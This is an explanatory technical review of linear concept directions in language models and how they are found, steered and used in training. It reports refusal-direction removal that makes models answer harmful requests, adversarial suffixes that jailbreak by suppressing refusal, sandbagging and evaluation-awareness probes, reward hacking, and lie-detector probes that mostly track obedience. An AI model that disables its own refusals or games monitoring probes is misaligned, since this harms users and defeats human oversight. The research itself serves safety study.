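# Linear concept directions as training objectives for language models

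## What a concept direction is and how it can enter training

A concept direction is a vector inside a language model that tracks an idea, such as refusal, honesty or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The further the model's internal state lies along the vector, the more of the idea there is in the text the model is reading or writing. Researchers mostly apply concept directions to finished models, to monitor them or change how they behave. Newer work uses the directions during training, but it is still unclear whether a model trained this way acquires the intended behaviour or only something that tends to accompany it.

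These vectors come out of the way a language model predicts text. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each one, a probability for every token that could come next. It starts by looking up a vector for each token, typically a list of several thousand numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers: 80 of them in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token's vector alone. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes a new one and adds it on:

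h ← h + Attn(h, earlier tokens)

h ← h + MLP(h)

This running sum is the residual stream. Its value at one layer for one token is an activation, written h. The weights are the numbers that determine what the lookup, the attention blocks and the MLPs compute. Unlike activations, which differ at every token, the weights stay the same from one text to the next.

The projection, or score, measures how far an activation h lies along a direction d. It is the dot product of the two lists, which we compute by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. For example, in a toy model whose activations have only two numbers, if d = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (17, 6), the score is 0.6 × 17 + 0.8 × 6 = 15.

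### Two ways to find a direction

Both usual methods begin with contrasting examples, some that show the concept and some that do not. The simpler one averages the activations of each group and subtracts:

d = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Researchers then often divide d by its length, so that only its direction matters. They also have to choose a layer and a token position, and practice varies. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) uses the activation at the last token of the user's message. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method for "persona vectors", which track character traits. The model answers questions under one system prompt that elicits the trait and another that suppresses it, and researchers average the activations over all the tokens of each response.

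The other method trains a small classifier, called a probe, on the same activations. A logistic-regression probe computes p = σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Training chooses w and b so that p is high for examples with the concept and low for the rest. The weight vector w is the concept direction, and b sets the threshold. *RAPTOR* (2026) fits a logistic probe and then adds its weights to activations to steer the model. Non-linear probes can be more accurate, but they do not naturally yield one reusable vector.

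The two methods can disagree even on clean data. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why with a case that is easy to put into numbers. Let the concept be flattery, and let the length of the reply also leave a trace in the activations, along a line that is not at right angles to the flattery line. Four replies might look like this:

| Reply | Activation | Score along the mean difference, (0.6, 0.8) | Score along the logistic weights, (−1, 7) |
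|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering, long | (17, 6) | 15 | 25 |
| Flattering, short | (−11, 2) | −5 | 25 |
| Plain, long | (11, −2) | 5 | −25 |
| Plain, short | (−17, −6) | −15 | −25 |

The group means are (3, 4) and (−3, −4), so their difference is (6, 8), or (0.6, 0.8) as a unit vector. This is the true flattery direction, since adding (6, 8) to the long plain reply gives exactly the long flattering one. But scores along it also depend on reply length, and the short flattering reply scores below the long plain one. Logistic regression without further constraints converges to the direction (−1, 7), which cancels the effect of length and separates the groups perfectly. However, this direction is 45 degrees from the flattery direction, so adding a multiple of it to a plain reply never produces the flattering reply of the same length.

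The direction that classifies best is not necessarily the one that most influences a model's answers. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments with true and false statements, probes built from mean differences classified about as well as logistic regression, but intervening on their directions changed the models' answers more. To classify more data of the same kind, Marks and Tegmark also multiply the mean difference by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, which is classical linear discriminant analysis. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that logistic regression and the closely related linear support vector machine were the most accurate probes for truth, with mean differences reasonably close.

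The AUC is the usual measure of how well a score separates two groups. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Of the four flattering–plain pairs in the table, the mean difference orders three correctly, for an AUC of 0.75, and the logistic weights order all four correctly, for an AUC of 1.0.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built a probe to detect whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use. One of their contrasting pairs asks Llama-3.3-70B whether it is aware of being evaluated and differs only in the answer letter, A for yes or B for no. They took the mean difference in activations at such answer tokens as the probe's direction. To score a new prompt, they computed the dot product of this direction with the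 activation at every token, averaged the results, and compared the average with a threshold. Their final probe reached an AUC of 0.816, against 0.517 for a random vector at the same layer and 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length. The 0.816 is somewhat inflated because they chose the probe's layer, out of 80, by performance on the same test data, but the gap over a random vector is still large.

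### Steering a finished model

That linear directions exist at all for many concepts is an empirical finding, and an approximate one. Where it holds, it suggests an intervention: change the activation along the direction while the model runs. The common form adds a multiple of the direction at a chosen layer,

h′ = h + αd

with α positive to strengthen the concept and negative to weaken it. Lambert gives the gradations for a persona vector for "evil": at α = 0.5 the advice turns slightly less ethical, at 1.5 the model suggests manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it writes extreme content with apparent enthusiasm. The alternative removes whatever component the activation has along d, which for a d of length 1 is

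h′ = h − d(d·h)

For the long flattering reply above, that means subtracting 15 × (0.6, 0.8) = (9, 12) from the activation. The result, (8, −6), has a score of zero.

Neither operation changes the weights. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) uses this to distinguish steering from fine-tuning. An operator can switch steering off and recover the original model, while fine-tuning is hard to reverse. Removal can also be made permanent with a one-time edit to the weights that involves no learning. Because removal is linear, one can apply it in advance to every weight matrix W that writes into the residual stream, replacing W with W − ddᵀW. Glass and colleagues edited five open models this way, fully in three and with a tuned strength in two, to suppress the refusal direction. The average refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 0.90 to 0.06.

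A change made to an activation in the middle of the network may not reach the end intact. Hewitt, in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, points out that later layers respond non-linearly to the altered activation, so their contributions change too. A direction that is good for reading a concept can therefore be poor for steering, and steering has to be tested for each concept. Nguyen and colleagues tested it with their evaluation probes on a model they had instructed to underperform, which had cut its accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering along the probe directions recovered less than 5% of the loss, while a prompt suffix suggesting that the model was in real deployment recovered 83%.

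### Four ways into training

Training, unlike steering, changes the model's weights. It uses a loss, a number that is lower when the model does better. Each training step computes the loss's gradient, which measures how a slight change to each weight would affect the loss, and then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss.

Three kinds of training matter here. Supervised fine-tuning lowers the loss on example texts by making their tokens more probable. Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. The standard method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model, called the policy, writes complete responses (rollouts), each rollout receives a numerical reward, and the update makes high-reward responses more likely.

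Reinforcement learning usually also includes a KL penalty, which holds the policy near its starting point. The quantity to maximise becomes

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities π have moved from those of the starting model, π_ref. A large β keeps the policy close. A small one leaves it freer to chase reward.

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, lists four ways to use a model's internals in training. He mainly argues that this research is worth doing, but the list is useful by itself.

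The most direct route adds a function of the activations to the loss and differentiates through it. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, do this with a frozen logistic-regression probe:

L_total = L_LM + λ · p_probe(h)

L_LM is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, p_probe(h) is the probability of toxicity that the probe assigns to the averaged activation at one layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of a linear score d·h with respect to h is d, so each update pushes activations backward along the probe's direction, and backpropagation turns that push into weight changes in the layers below. This gives training more exact information about what lowers the score than any other route does.

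A score can instead enter as a reward, with no gradient passing through the probe. The update depends only on which rollouts scored well. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, train Google's Gemma-3-12B this way to repair its own factual errors. When one probe flags a claim as probably invented, the policy maintains, retracts or corrects it, and other probes score the repair. Those scores come from the activations of the original model, called a frozen reader, as it reads the policy's text. A policy under a frozen reader can raise its reward only by writing something different. If the probe read the policy's own activations, the policy could in principle also raise its reward by representing the same text differently. Wehner and Fritz's second method also passes no gradient through the probe. They sample five responses to each prompt, label the one with the lowest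 toxicity score as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected, and run DPO on the pairs.

Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback already scores text with a linear function of activations. Its reward models are language models with a small linear layer on the final activation, which, as a commenter under Nanda's post observes, is basically a probe. The main difference is that developers normally train the rest of the reward model as well, whereas a concept probe reads activations that nobody has trained for the purpose.

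On the third route no score appears anywhere. The trainer alters the activations during fine-tuning, by adding a vector or removing a direction, and leaves the alteration out afterwards. In Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, the altered activation is

h̃ = h + εv

at one layer and every token, where v is the vector for an unwanted trait and the training data display that trait. Adding the very thing one wants to avoid looks perverse. The rationale, in Lambert's account, is that the added vector already supplies the shift that the data call for, so the weights have less need to learn it, and once the vector is gone the trait should be mostly absent.

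Finally, any of these can be run with the probe refitted during training; Nanda's example is a new probe every 100 steps. Refitting keeps the direction matched to the model as it changes. It also means that whenever the model's activations shift so that one probe no longer works, a new one is fitted to them. Nanda suspects that this would make the training more effective and the final model harder to probe.

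Steering applies a fixed push, such as subtracting (6, 8) from the activation in the flattery example. All four training routes instead fix only the target and search for any weights that improve it. Suppose the target is a lower score along (0.6, 0.8), and the model currently writes long flattering replies, which score 15. Dropping the flattery lowers the score to 5, while keeping the flattery and shortening the reply lowers it to −5. Training on the score alone will favor the second change, and the penalty will appear to have worked even though the flattery remains. The logistic direction avoids this problem with length, because length varied among the examples used to find it, but it does not protect against features that did not vary there. Nanda makes the general point that gradient descent takes the path of least resistance, so an intervention during training needs to be harder to get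 around than the desired change is to learn.

Glass and colleagues found that fine-tuning can easily restore a model's refusals, largely without undoing the weight edit that suppressed them. After removing or weakening the refusal direction in five models, they fine-tuned the models on ordinary instruction data, of which roughly 0.1% were refusals. The mean refusal rate climbed back from 0.06 to 0.61, though on average the fine-tuning reversed only about 0.4% of the weight edit.

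## How far safety concepts are linear

Glass and colleagues' models may have relearned refusal so easily because refusal does not lie along a single line. Researchers often call a concept "linear", but the word can mean any of three different claims, and readers can easily mistake evidence for one for evidence for another.

A concept is readable if a linear probe can detect it in the activations. It is steerable if adding or removing a direction changes the model's behaviour as expected. A direction is complete if removing it leaves nothing of the concept. These properties don't always occur together. Nguyen and colleagues' evaluation probes were readable but barely steerable. A direction can also be steerable but incomplete. For example, a model may refuse because of either of two directions, so removing one leaves the other in place.

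Which of these properties are needed depends on how the direction is used in training. A reward from a frozen reader needs only readability, because the reader works as a classifier of text. The concept must be readable on unfamiliar text too, since the policy may drift toward responses unlike the examples used to fit the probe. A loss on the policy's own activations also requires that the behaviour depend on the direction, because otherwise training can lower the score without changing the behaviour. The direction must also be complete, or training can lower the score while the concept remains encoded along other directions.

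Adding a trait vector during fine-tuning requires steerability, because the vector has to produce the shift that the weights would otherwise learn. Removing a direction during fine-tuning requires completeness, because otherwise the weights can learn the trait along another direction. Completeness matters less when the probe is refitted, because each new probe can pick up what the last one missed. However, the concept has to stay readable at every refit.

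### Refusal, truth and sycophancy

The best-known evidence for a single direction concerns refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each template token after the instruction. From these candidate vectors, they kept the one that, on separate validation prompts, best suppressed refusal when removed and best induced it when added, while otherwise changing the model little.

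The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Removing the chosen direction at every layer and token led them to answer many of these. Adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be dangerous.

Steering can therefore induce or suppress refusal in every model tested. The evidence that a single vector captures all of refusal is weaker, because Arditi and colleagues selected each vector for how well it steered, which doesn't rule out other vectors that also steer. Something else may also hold back harmful answers. When they made the removal permanent by editing the weights, they tested the edited models on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. The edited Qwen models complied with 78% to 84% of them. Llama-2 7B complied with 80% without a system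 prompt, but only 23% with its default one, which contains safety guidelines. For Llama-2 70B, the figures were 63% and 4%.

Truth is the other classic case. Marks and Tegmark used visualisations, probes and interventions, and concluded that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements linearly. They also located this representation in particular hidden states.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose a mechanism that could explain why a model trained only to predict text separates true from false. They trained a one-layer toy transformer on data in which true statements appear with other true statements and false ones with other false ones, so whether a text has been true so far helps to predict what comes next. The model memorised individual facts within a few steps, then learned more slowly to separate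 true from false linearly, which lowered its prediction loss. Experiments on pretrained language models supported the same pattern. If truth directions generally arise this way, they may partly reflect how reliable the surrounding text is, as well as whether a particular claim is true.

Within a single model, how well sycophancy can be read can differ from how well it can be steered. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a user doubts a correct answer. It tests two small models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. After each answer the user objects, for example with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The sycophancy rate is the share of correct first answers that become wrong after the objection.

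They trained logistic probes on the residual stream, on the output of each MLP and on the output of each attention head. (An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, each bringing in its own selection of information from earlier tokens.) In Gemma the residual-stream probe reached 99.6% accuracy and the best MLP probe 97.3%. Some of this may come from wording, since a sycophantic reply often opens with an apology. Steering along the probe directions gave these sycophancy rates:

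| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random vector, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Probe direction, MLP | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |

Steering the residual stream, where the probe was almost perfect, did not help Gemma. It seemed to help Llama, but a random vector helped slightly more, so only the attention-head result clearly depends on the direction. On two other question sets, attention-head steering lowered the rate by 0.9 to 7.6 points. Genadi and colleagues suggest that attention-head steering works because these heads carry information from the user's objection into the model's reply. A trainer who placed a loss wherever the probe was most accurate could easily have picked a site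 that has little effect on the behaviour.

The sycophancy direction also differs from the reverse of the truth direction. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Across attention heads, the mean cosine between the sycophancy and truth directions was −0.22. Steering Gemma along the truth direction made its first and second answers more accurate but left the sycophancy rate unchanged.

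### Several directions for refusal

A mean difference yields only one vector, so it cannot show whether other refusal directions exist. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead. They froze the model and adjusted a vector until removing it made the model answer harmful requests and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. A KL penalty discouraged vectors whose removal changed the model's answers to harmless requests.

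Optimised vectors controlled refusal about as well as mean-difference vectors, or better, and had smaller side effects. Removing the mean-difference vector from Qwen 2.5 14B lowered its TruthfulQA score from 70.8 to 63.3, while removing the optimised vector lowered it only to 67.9. The mean-difference vector evidently captures something besides refusal.

Next they looked for whole families of directions. A concept cone contains every vector of the form

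r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

where the b's are unit vectors at right angles to each other. With two of them, the cone is a quarter of a plane. Every direction in the cone has to work as a refusal direction, including b₁ and b₂ themselves. Two researchers could therefore each find a valid refusal direction and discover that the cosine between them is zero.

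Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by drawing 256 vectors from it and removing them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest vectors in a cone got worse as the number of dimensions increased, especially in small models, and performance in Gemma 2 2B dropped beyond four dimensions.

Right angles do not guarantee that two directions act independently, because later layers mix them. When the team removed one of two orthogonal refusal directions, the other also became weaker in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition: removing either direction must leave the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer. In symbols, for directions u and v,

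cos(h, u) = cos(h without v, u) and cos(h, v) = cos(h without u, v)

They trained vectors to satisfy this as closely as possible and found several that still controlled refusal, though each new one was weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these vectors at once produced more successful jailbreaks, meaning answers to requests the model should refuse. Removing four or more together produced more jailbreaks than removing the mean-difference direction. Removing several mean-difference vectors from different layers brought no such increase.

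Gradient descent might find a vector that breaks refusal even if the model never uses it. To test this, the team trained adversarial suffixes, strings of tokens added to a harmful request, to suppress one of the independent directions. The suffixes suppressed it and jailbroke the model 36% of the time. However, the team also optimized the suffixes directly for compliance. The test shows that inputs can move activations along this direction, but not that ordinary prompts do.

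Removing a single direction from a cone is often enough to disable refusal, so the evidence for cones does not contradict Arditi and colleagues' experiments. But adding b₂ alone can cause a refusal, so the score along b₁ does not measure everything that makes a model refuse. A loss that lowers the score along b₁ leaves b₂ available, and fine-tuning can restore refusal without restoring b₁. The recovery in Glass and colleagues' models is consistent with this.

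Safety training seems to change a model's activations along several directions. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreak prompts. At each layer, they fitted a linear map from the activations before fine-tuning to those after. They then used singular value decomposition to split the change into orthogonal directions ranked by size.

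In later layers, the largest direction predicted refusal about as accurately as a probe. Smaller directions matched particular features of jailbreak prompts. In one example, a direction at layer 14 responded mainly to "Imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and another responded to the "happy to help" opening that the attacker told the model to use. These smaller directions feed into the large one. Even the safety-trained model refused less when the words that trigger them were deleted from harmful prompts.

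None of the directions was close to the probe's weight vector, but the best of the first hundred was almost as accurate as the probe. Pan and colleagues infer that the probe adds up several safety features. Choosing the best of a hundred directions somewhat inflates its accuracy relative to the probe's. Their method also finds only what changed in this round of training, so it would miss any feature the model already had.

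All of these experiments concern unsafe requests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of requests, in 11 categories. Some involve hate speech or crime, and others are questions that treat the model as a person, leave out necessary information or ask for something it cannot do. They computed a mean-difference direction for each category. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly at right angles.

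Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless made the model refuse almost everything, but the style of refusal differed. Some directions produced moral judgements, some short expressions of confusion, and one made the model stress that it is not human. To explain this, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They found a core set of dictionary directions that recurred across refusal categories, and a long tail tied to particular styles or topics.

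Removing a direction gave different results. The table below shows the share of previously refused prompts, from all the categories, that the models answered afterward.

| Direction removed | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one category (range over 11) | 0–14% | 14–39% | 1–74% |
| From a mixture of all 11 categories | 81% | 70% | 87% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with another of their tests, in which removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals of unsafe requests but left refusal rates of 30% to 50% on the other kinds of request. Both tests show that removing a direction derived from one kind of refusal can leave other kinds in place. The mixed direction is still a single vector, so the breadth of the examples used to derive a direction may matter more to a trainer than the number of directions.

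The examples can also blur two concepts. Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful instructions with harmless ones, and the models refused nearly all the harmful ones, so their data could not separate harmfulness from refusal. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted a harmfulness direction at the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the template tokens after it, and showed by intervention that the two mechanisms are separable. Under some successful jailbreaks, the model still represented the request as harmful while it complied, so a high harmfulness score does not mean that the model will refuse. A trainer who rewards a high refusal score might also get a model that refuses more often but recognises harm no better.

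### Reward hacking as a subspace

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. It can take many forms, which makes it less plausible that a single direction represents it. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied it in eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. The benchmark has 1,203 pairs of responses in 13 categories. Each pair has one good response and one with a targeted flaw, such as a fake legal authority or a missing caveat.

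The models' weaknesses were very uneven. GRM-Llama-3.2, a 3-billion-parameter model, preferred the good response every time in one category of broken legal reasoning, but only 21% of the time when the hacked response's only flaw was missing caveats.

The linear layer at the end of each model, called the reward head, gives the reward r = w·h. For each of the three or four categories on which a model did worst, Liu and colleagues took the mean difference between hacked and good responses, using only pairs in which the model had preferred the hacked one. These vectors span a subspace, which contains every combination of them. They edited the reward head by

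w′ = w − αPw

where P projects onto the subspace. Setting α = 1 removes the whole component, but they used values between 1.1 and 2.5. At those strengths the component changes sign, so the edited head marks responses down for features it used to reward. On held-out pairs from the targeted categories, the models chose the good response 21.1 percentage points more often on average.

To see what the directions contained, Liu and colleagues split each one into a part aligned with general writing style and a remainder. Removing only the style part lowered the average preference for good responses by 0.81 points, while removing only the remainder raised it by 5.32. Removing the full directions raised it by 16.67. The researchers conclude that reward hacking arises from several directions that interact.

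The gap is weaker evidence for interaction than it appears. A pair counts as fixed only when the good response scores higher than the hacked one, so two partial corrections can each fix few pairs but together fix many, even if their effects on the reward just add up. The split also compares whole directions with their parts, rather than several directions with one direction pooled over all the categories. For refusal, a pooled direction did very well. The experiment does show that a handful of category directions capture much of what these reward models get wrong.

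### Whether different methods find the same direction

A direction also depends on how researchers construct it. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of constructing one from the same activations. They trained a small, 3-million-parameter transformer to reach a target number by combining some of six given numbers. Given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, for example, it can reach 425 by computing 10 × 50 − 75. The model writes out its search step by step and backtracks when it abandons an approach. A program labels each step exactly by checking whether the target is still within reach. A separate label records whether the final answer is correct, which it was 71% of the time.

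Two of the methods are the logistic probe and the mean difference. The third freezes the model and optimises a vector to maximise the probability of a correct final answer when the vector is added. If correctness had a single direction, all three methods should come close to it.

The three directions agreed only in part. Probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUC that rose to about 0.94 near the end of a solution. But in the residual stream and the MLPs, the optimised vector was little more similar to the other two than a random vector would be. The agreement was closer in a few attention heads. The choice of label also mattered, since the mean differences for "the target is still within reach" and "the final answer will be correct" had a cosine of only about 0.5 in attention heads.

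None of the three methods gave a direction that reliably steered the model to better answers. No attention-head setting corrected more than 5 of 256 answers, and the settings that corrected 5 made 3 or 4 others wrong.

This model is tiny and has one narrow skill, so the result may not carry over to chat models. Correctness is also unlikely to be steerable, because one fixed vector can hardly specify which numbers to multiply, though it may be enough to make a model refuse.

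Vectors that point in different directions can also have similar effects. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports on seven vectors built from different types of prompt. The vectors could differ substantially, but the sizes of their effects on behaviour were highly correlated. Similarly, all 11 of Joad and colleagues' directions produced refusals.

Steering can work even when valid vectors for a concept disagree, because any vector that produces the behaviour is enough. But a training loss lowers the score along the one vector the trainer chose, and the score along another valid vector at right angles to it can stay the same.

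Part of a concept may also be non-linear. For example, a concept might make some feature of the activations more variable without changing its average. The difference in means between activations with and without the concept would then be zero, even though the two groups differ. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) analyse this case mathematically, under a simplified model of activations, in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*. They pass activations through a random non-linear map into a larger space, steer there and map the result back. In jailbreaking tests, this beat ordinary mean-difference steering by about 6 points on Gemma 2 9B and 5 on Qwen 2.5 3B, with smaller gains on the other models. At least for refusal, ordinary linear steering seems to miss only a modest part of the usable signal.

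### How reliably steering works

Steering needs no training run, so a trainer who uses a direction should be able to show an advantage over steering with it. In some respects this is not hard, because steering can be unreliable. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that for some concepts, irrelevant biases contributed substantially to how well steering worked on each input. Vectors often carried over to new settings, but for several concepts a reasonable change to the prompt made them fail.

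*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* confirms that the average effect of steering can be misleading. For many behaviours, steering shifted the model's outputs as intended on average, but the effect varied greatly between prompts and on some was the opposite of what was intended. Some behaviours were also much easier to steer than others.

On *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering, sparse autoencoders steered less well than simple baselines. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts this result. When Jørgensen and Hansen used supervision to select and label the autoencoders' features, steering with those features came close to the benchmark's fine-tuning reference, LoRA. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weight matrices.

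Prompting is another alternative to steering. In the sycophancy experiments, a short system prompt cut Llama's sycophancy rate from 51.7% to 37.5%, about half the reduction from steering, but had no effect on Gemma's rate. The prompt also raised the accuracy of first answers by about 10 points in Gemma and 7 in Llama, whereas steering barely changed it.

For safety, the most serious weakness of steering is that it does not help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Joad and colleagues tested steering on 200 prompts, half of which the model should refuse, chosen so that the unsteered model was right exactly half the time. Strong steering along any of the 11 refusal directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts, but also at least 93% of the harmless ones, so its overall accuracy stayed between 49% and 51.5%.

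Fine-tuning without a concept direction can change a model's behavior on some requests and not others. In Pan and colleagues' work, ordinary safety fine-tuning cut the average harmfulness of responses to jailbreaks from 0.65 to 0.05 on a standard score. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, the fine-tuned model correctly chose whether to refuse or answer 90% of the time. Training with a concept direction therefore has to improve on ordinary fine-tuning as well as on steering.

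## Why one direction measures several things

A single direction usually responds to several concepts. In the flattery example, the direction also responded to reply length, so training could lower the score just by shortening the reply. A concept such as refusal can also have several directions.

One direction measures several things partly because the model has limited room to represent them separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. The paper attributes this to superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the text, such as being written in French, that the model represents as a vector. A space of n dimensions holds only n vectors at right angles to each other, but the number of vectors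 that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

When a model stores more features than it has dimensions, the features interfere, so when one is present, others look slightly present too. This does little harm if each feature is absent from most texts, because two overlapping features then rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged in a regular pentagon. The cosine is 0.31 between neighbours in the pentagon and −0.81 between non-neighbours, so no direction in the plane responds to one feature alone.

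*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that finding polysemantic neurons does not prove that superposition made them polysemantic. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) provides more direct evidence, having found strong superposition in four families of open language models.

### The score as a sum

Suppose the features have vectors f₁, f₂ and so on, and aᵢ is the strength of feature i in a given text. The activation is then

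h = Σ aᵢfᵢ

and the score along any direction w is

w·h = Σ aᵢ(w·fᵢ)

The score is a sum of contributions from every feature whose vector is not at right angles to w. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses this sum to distinguish the vector a model adds when a feature is present from the vector that best reads the feature. A good reading vector must be nearly at right angles to the vectors of all the other features, but it need not point the same way as the feature's own vector. The logistic weights (−1, 7) in the earlier flattery example are a reading vector of this kind. Making a reply longer moves the activation by (28, 4), which changes the score by −28 + 28 = 0.

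A reading vector with a few thousand entries cannot cancel every other feature if there are many more features than entries. Garg and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions needed for accurate linear readings grows roughly with the square of the number of features present at once. For non-linear methods, it grows only in proportion to that number. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a million features, 100 of them present at once. Non-linear methods would need about 920 dimensions and linear ones about 20,000, while a typical model has 4,096. Both estimates are rough because they assume that the unknown constants in the formulas equal one.

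The interference from any one feature is usually tiny. Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, either positive or negative. If 100 other features are present at strength one, together they shift the score by about 0.16 when the signs of their cosines are random, but by 1.6 when the signs all agree.

Directions in real language models probably overlap in systematic ways. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists of which common words appear in passages of Wikipedia. Under tight compression, or with a penalty on large weights, the networks gave similar vectors to words that occur together, so that "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". They suggest that this also explains why related features cluster in language models. If they are right, a deception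 direction will overlap most with the directions for whatever usually accompanies deception in text. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes this structural interference from incidental interference, and notes that changing one feature inevitably disturbs others.

### Confounded examples

Overlap is a property of the model, whereas confounding comes from the examples that researchers use to find the direction. Suppose the deceptive examples also happen to be more formal than the honest ones. The mean difference, as Pham and colleagues write it, is

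d = Σ (mean aᵢ⁺ − mean aᵢ⁻) fᵢ

so every feature whose average differs between the two groups enters the direction. Formality would enter even if its vector were exactly at right angles to the one for deception. Better examples can remove this problem, but they cannot remove overlap.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, built steering vectors for ten concepts, first from examples with a natural mix of topics and then from examples deliberately confounded so that about 90% shared one topic. With the confounded examples, the cosine between the steering vector and the topic direction reached 0.849, and the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583, so the topic accounts for essentially all of the loss.

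Lie detectors have confounders that nobody introduced deliberately. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on Llama 3.3 70B. The first test compared the model's ordinary, true answers with the false ones it gave when told to play a character such as a flat-earther. The system prompt alone is enough to tell these answers apart, so the second test placed both after the same flat-earther prompt. The third test checked whether the probes track truth or obedience. The model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the test compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the format, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table gives the AUC for four of the probes.

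| What the probe's training examples contrast | Role-play | Role-play, same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |

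An AUC below 0.5 means the probe mostly ranked the false answer as more truthful. Only one of the eight probes beat chance on the obedience test, and that one ranked answers backwards on two other tests. Most of these probes evidently respond to whether the model is following instructions, which usually goes along with honesty. More data of the same kind does not help. The probe in the last row had the largest training set, with 129,776 replies, and did worst.

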